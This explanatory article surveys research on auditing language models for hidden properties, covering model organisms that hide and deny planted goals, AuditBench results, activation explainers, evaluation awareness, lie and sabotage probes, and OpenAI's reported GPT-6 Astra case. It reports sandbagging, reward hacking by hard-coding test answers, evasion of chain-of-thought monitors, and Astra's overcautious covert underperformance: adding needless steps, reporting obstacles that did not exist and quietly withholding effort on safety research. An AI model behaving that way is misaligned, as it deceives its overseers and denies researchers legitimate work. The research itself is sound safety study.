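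The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also reported substantial progress on a narrow case, networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the last set of weights is trained. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist (*Returning to ARC*, 2026). He gives less than a 50% chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He adds that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks by its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

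### Objections to the principle

The matching sampling principle is a conjecture about every possible network, but the evidence for it is a handful of solved cases, mostly random ones. ARC argues that a surprising regularity always has a reason, and that mathematicians and physicists have usually managed to find it. That record may be misleading, since people tend to study regularities they have some hope of explaining. The principle does not contradict the hardness results for inference, because sampling can already estimate an unconditional probability to within a fixed additive error. But estimating a rare probability accurately in relative terms is NP-hard in general, so an estimator that did this quickly would have to rely on the explanation or on some special structure in trained networks.

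A more basic problem is that "mechanistic" has no clear definition, as the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges. Ordinary sampling meets the time and error conditions, so without the requirement to be mechanistic, the principle is trivially true. The paper offers a working rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to the parts of a network, so a correlation between two neurons in 100 runs does not count as evidence that they are correlated in general. This is clear enough to reject most bad candidates, and researchers can still check whether a given algorithm beats sampling. But nobody can prove or refute the conjecture as a whole until "mechanistic" is clearly defined.

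Real inputs are a further difficulty. The results so far assume inputs from a bell curve or another distribution with a known formula, but the requests people send to a chatbot are known only from examples. The Alignment Research Center suggests learning the input distribution from data and reserving mechanistic analysis for the model, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data to fool them. This seems right for ordinary requests but less convincing for jailbreaks, because attackers choose their inputs to defeat the developer's expectations. A distribution learned from last month's requests may give next month's attack almost no probability.

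Finally, the estimate needs a precise definition of harm, which is possible for narrow harms. Wu and Hilton suggest that code could count as buggy if a second language model, asked to check it for bugs, reports any. For broader harms, a capable model might produce harmful outputs that the detector passes as safe. The Alignment Research Center would like to flag outputs that look safe for an unusual reason, but it admits that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture, and it describes the question of what to align a model to as the most neglected part of its plan. Until someone solves this, an estimate of one in a billion covers only the harm that the detector can recognise.

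## How well do auditors find hidden properties in practice?

Auditors often find hidden properties that researchers planted, but success rates range from less than 3% to more than 90%, depending on the model, the tools and how much the auditor knows in advance. No such rate exists for properties that nobody planted, because nobody knows how many of them auditors have missed.

Most of the evidence comes from *model organisms*, models that researchers have trained to have a particular goal, belief or habit and not admit it. The auditor doesn't know what the property is, but the researchers do, so they can check the auditor's answer.

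### A blind audit by four teams

Samuel Marks and co-authors ran an early audit of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The target was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that did whatever it believed *reward models* would score highly. A reward model grades a chatbot's answers during training, and the chatbot can learn to exploit its mistakes. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the target had learned of 52 preferences that an invented study attributed to all reward models, and it acted on 47 of them. Some were harmless, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but others could hurt someone, such as not recommending a visit to the doctor.

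Auditors had to find the motive behind these habits. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This suggests that access matters, but four teams are a small sample, and the result doesn't show how much the weights and the training data each helped.

Later audits by AI agents suggest that the training data mattered more. Trenton Bricken and co-authors found that agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented study. The first autoencoder may have helped mainly by letting agents search for incriminating text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that agents did better with only the early training data, which contained the study, than with all of it. Agents given all the data mostly searched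 the later stages of training, where they expected misalignment to start.

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published another auditing game, which tested ten ways of detecting *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. Black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, built from 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then submits ten guesses. It succeeds if another model judges that any of them describes the hidden behaviour. The auditor makes 16 attempts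 for each combination of Llama version and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
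| The same three tools without a helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts and returns all the answers. Without it, agents rarely used the tools well. They never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

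White-box tools helped only on the easier models. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations, and some resisted questioning more strongly. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and resisted less, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models that resisted more strongly.

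The type of model mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the easiest group, but no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest. Nobody knows which group a real misaligned model would resemble.

One of the main difficulties is what Sheshadri and colleagues call a *tool-to-agent gap*, where a tool can turn up good evidence that the agent then fails to use. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Tools can also mislead agents. Models steered towards honesty often confessed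 to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed up on these false confessions.

All 56 models had hidden behaviours, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. Even if an auditor never did, a clean report would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose a model has a 10% prior probability of a hidden behaviour like these. If the auditor would find it 58% of the time, a clean report lowers the probability to 4.5%. At the 22% success rate of the hardest group, a clean report lowers the probability only to 8%.

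### Secrets that a model uses but denies

Auditing is easier when the auditor knows what kind of secret to look for. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model that use a piece of information but deny having it. The first gives hints about a secret word, the second follows an encoded instruction, and the third answers as if it knew the user's gender. The auditor was a smaller language model that knew which of these secrets it was looking for. It had one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the instruction.

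The auditor found the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time by either writing the start of the model's answer or having the model write the user's side of the conversation. Neither method worked well on the secret word when the auditor asked about it directly. Two white-box methods helped less: a sparse autoencoder and the *logit lens*, which shows what the next token would be if the model stopped computing at a middle layer. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations often contain no trace of the secret at that moment.

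White-box methods looked much better in an earlier draft of the paper. The models hiding the word and the gender were trained on a small, narrow set of examples, which biased their activations towards the secret on every topic. The advantage shrank after Cywiński and colleagues mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data. Narrow training may also make other planted properties easy to find.

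### Turning activations into text

A *natural language autoencoder* describes a model's activations in ordinary English. It consists of two modified copies of the model, and works like this:

1. Take the list of numbers that the original model computes at one layer for one token.
2. The first copy, the *verbaliser*, turns this list into a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, sees only these paragraphs and tries to recover the list.
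4. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to an accurate reconstruction, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

The score is the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

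The reconstruction training needs no examples of correct descriptions, which nobody has, but it could in principle produce a code that only the reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

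In one success, researchers investigated an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian even before the user's message contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

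The tool also helped with Marks's model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data found the hidden motive 12 to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it. When the autoencoder was trained on a later layer, its output described some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

### Evaluation awareness that a model does not mention

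*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is or may be being tested. Developers usually detect it when the model mentions it in its reasoning, but a model could recognise a test without saying so. To look for such cases in Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated an explanation for each. They counted a response as showing evaluation awareness if any explanation referred to a test.

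In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of responses counted as aware of being tested, although Claude never mentioned a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary use of Claude's website. Of 50 internal coding sessions, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Treating this 4% as background noise, the researchers found rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those Claude never mentioned being tested.

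Nobody can check these rates against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the rates moved in the expected direction. They were higher on tests than in real use, and they stayed the same or fell when the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. The rates rose when the researchers steered the model's activations towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered away from it.

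Steering is the most convincing of these checks because it doesn't change the prompt. With the other two, which do, a verbaliser could produce the same pattern by recognising a test-like topic and guessing the rest. Steering may still change what the model goes on to write, though.

The percentages mean little on their own because they depend on how many tokens the researchers read. If signs of awareness were scattered at random, a rate of 16% from 50 tokens would become more than 80% from 500. The method can also miss obvious cases. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than Claude openly expressed, probably because the 50 tokens rarely came from the relevant sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measurement only to compare evaluations or conditions.

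Newer models also show signs of being aware that they are being evaluated. The newsletter Transformer reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned this much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it writes out less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this made its tests less informative. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI found still more signs of awareness in the next version. That version was also better at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests.

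### When the explanations are wrong

Explanations from natural language autoencoders often include false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme are more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. They could check these claims against the text, but had no comparable check for claims about what the model was thinking.

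The training method partly explains the errors. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an accurate reconstruction shows only that the explanation contains enough information to identify the activation, and a false explanation can contain that too. For example, an explanation that names the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history. Experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support this argument. Deleting a false but related claim from an explanation hurt the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, though deleting a true claim hurt it most.

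More training may make the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant, but in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported details became more common even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. They limited this growth in three families of open models by training the explanations to distinguish between whole distributions of possible activations rather than to recover a single one.

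The explanations may also describe the prompt more than what the model infers about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Anurin that openly released versions mostly summarise their input. One model's reconstructor could use explanations written for another model, with a loss in performance equal to roughly 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. An auditor who reads "this is a safety evaluation" might therefore be seeing an accurate summary of a test that the model had not recognised as one.

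Explaining every token of a long conversation is also impractical, because each explanation takes about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend confirming any finding with a second method, as they did with the Russian answers.

### Probes for lies and sabotage

Probes, small classifiers that look for a property in a model's activations, take much less compute to run, but a probe trained on one kind of lie may not detect another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested this with models that lied because of an instruction in the prompt, and with 13 model organisms that denied a hidden belief or behaviour. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, where chance is 0.5.

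| Detector | Lies on instruction | Model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on its reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probabilities of its answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another language model that read the chain of thought did better on the model organisms, scoring 0.82. But this detector had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples whose chain of thought showed the hidden belief.

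They also rechecked a well-known earlier result, in which a probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. The published code set the alarm threshold incorrectly, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) got much better results on seven kinds of model organism from the same work, plus one of their own. They trained larger probes, some of which combine many layers and tokens, on 163,016 labelled transcripts. In most of these, the lie contradicts something earlier in the conversation, so the label doesn't depend on guessing what a model believes. To test a statement, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores with the model's reply filled in as "Yes" and as "No".

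The AUROC for ranking lies above honest answers was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight hidden goals. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two models with a hidden belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for a model that deliberately did badly at maths.

The two papers are hard to compare directly. Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the threshold for flagging a lie, and one of the earlier probes had an AUROC of 0.75 even though its balanced accuracy was close to chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the chain of thought, so their results are little evidence about lies that leave no sign there. The probes also did only about as well as a much simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying a lie. That method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the main probe.

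**When the goal is inactive.** Hollinsworth and colleagues' model secretly steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with free users. When the model denied this to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. When it gave free users the same denial, the probe flagged only 2% of the answers, no more than for honest answers. The model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to free users. An auditor who asked only as a free user would therefore have found nothing, even with full access to the activations.

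**Sabotage.** The same kind of probe can monitor agents while they work. In two sets of simulated tasks, some agents had instructions to pursue a harmful side task the user hadn't asked for. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on the two sets, slightly higher than the 0.977 and 0.976 reached by the best language models that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. With false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, the best probe for the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor using the language model Kimi K3. These agents were following instructions, and an agent that chose sabotage for itself might have different internal activations.

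When a hidden property is rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. If one denial in 1,000 is a lie, a probe that catches 94% of lies and flags 2% of honest answers will raise about 21 alarms per 1,000 denials, of which 20 are false. If each harmless step has a 1% chance of triggering an alarm and the errors are independent, an agent that takes 100 harmless steps has a 63% chance of triggering at least one.

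**Reward hacking.** False alarms matter less when the behaviour is common. If half of all runs contain it, even a mediocre detector's alarms are mostly right. In *reward hacking*, a model games the grading instead of doing the task. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, found it in 50 to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. The paper's definition is broad and covers copying a remembered solution as well as reasoning about hidden tests.

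Goodfire found the signal by comparing average activations on simple invented examples of code. It then searched internet text for passages that activated the signal strongly. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use, which suggests the signal represents a general idea of gaming a measure. Goodfire reports that its probes also catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss.

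### A flaw that nobody planted

In August 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed that when they used GPT-6 Astra for safety research, it added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then advanced quickly once the researcher switched to another model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

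Existing monitors did not flag GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety research tasks as misalignment. In most of the sessions where the model underperformed, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do so, according to OpenAI's November report, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

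OpenAI confirmed the problem with a matched comparison. Its researchers made pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. They scored each model's work against a hidden list of requirements. Astra met about 10% of the requirements in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on both.

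They also recalculated the gap after leaving out some of the runs:

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without a stated intention to withhold help secretly | 4.7 |
| Also without any ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 |

The gap almost disappears in the last row, so underperformance was associated with ethical doubts that rarely turned into a stated plan. The doubts may not have caused it, because they appeared after Astra had seen the task, and whatever triggered them could also have reduced its effort. The matched comparison is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the wording of each task. It shows that the safety framing reduced how much work Astra did, but not why it did so.

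No single session could have reliably shown a gap this small. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 490 independently scored requirements in each version. The real number would be higher because requirements from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

The effect was also visible in OpenAI's everyday work, though less clearly. In 0.25% of safety-related tasks and 0.11% of ordinary capabilities tasks, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to help less without saying so. It contained ethical doubts in 7.9% of the safety-related tasks and 2.9% of the capabilities tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, partly because an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, but it cannot rule out motives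 missing from the written reasoning.

### The missing labels

Smith and colleagues argue that a deception detector needs to be tested on examples known to be deceptive or honest, and that nobody has enough reliable examples of strategic deception. The uncertainty about Astra's motives illustrates this problem.

They compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. One could test this by seeing whether it stops whining when the owner is clearly sceptical. A model that gives a false answer after a trigger phrase raises the same question. Role-play is another difficulty, because a model told to play a dishonest character may be lying or just writing fiction.

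Cooney and colleagues found evidence for this concern in seven existing families of model organisms. Most of them showed little sign of holding the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One of Cywiński's models was meant to believe that the user was female, but on new tasks it assumed a male user 23% of the time.

Mistaken labels can make a worse lie detector score higher than a better one. If a fifth of the statements labelled as lies are things the model believes, or has no belief about, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of 0.90. A detector that merely recognised the topic of the planted behaviour could score 1.00.

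Hollinsworth and colleagues respond by setting aside intent and looking only for statements that the model believes are false. They accept any of three kinds of evidence that the model believes a statement is false: the conversation clearly establishes the truth, the model says the opposite once a particular pressure is gone, or the model did well in training that required it to learn the truth. The third kind still assumes that good performance in training reflects a belief.

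Cooney and colleagues check whether a planted belief affects a model's behavior on other tasks. They asked models with a hidden belief about the user's gender to translate sentences into French, where the right word endings can depend on the speaker's gender. Across tasks of this kind, the newer of their two base models acted on the planted belief 78% of the time and the older one 60%. They acknowledge that the approach is partly circular, because proving that a model is lying is itself a form of lie detection. The test can only include lies that some other method has already detected.

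A disagreement between a label and a detector is hard to settle, as the case of the model that deliberately did badly at maths shows. Cooney and colleagues had good evidence of its hidden behaviour, because it mentioned underperforming in its reasoning on 94% of new maths questions. When Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe failed on this model, they concluded that the model might not have believed it had the goal when it denied having it. They then put an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, and the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This supports their explanation, but the first result could also be described as a missed lie.

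How much this matters depends on what an auditor wants to claim. Cooney and colleagues think that current detectors are far from supporting a statement such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with at least 95% probability". They are more hopeful about detectors as one tool among several for catching bad behaviour. Scoring a detector for that purpose requires only a record of what the model did, such as deleting a file or leaving a task unfinished, but there is no such record for a model that is still waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.
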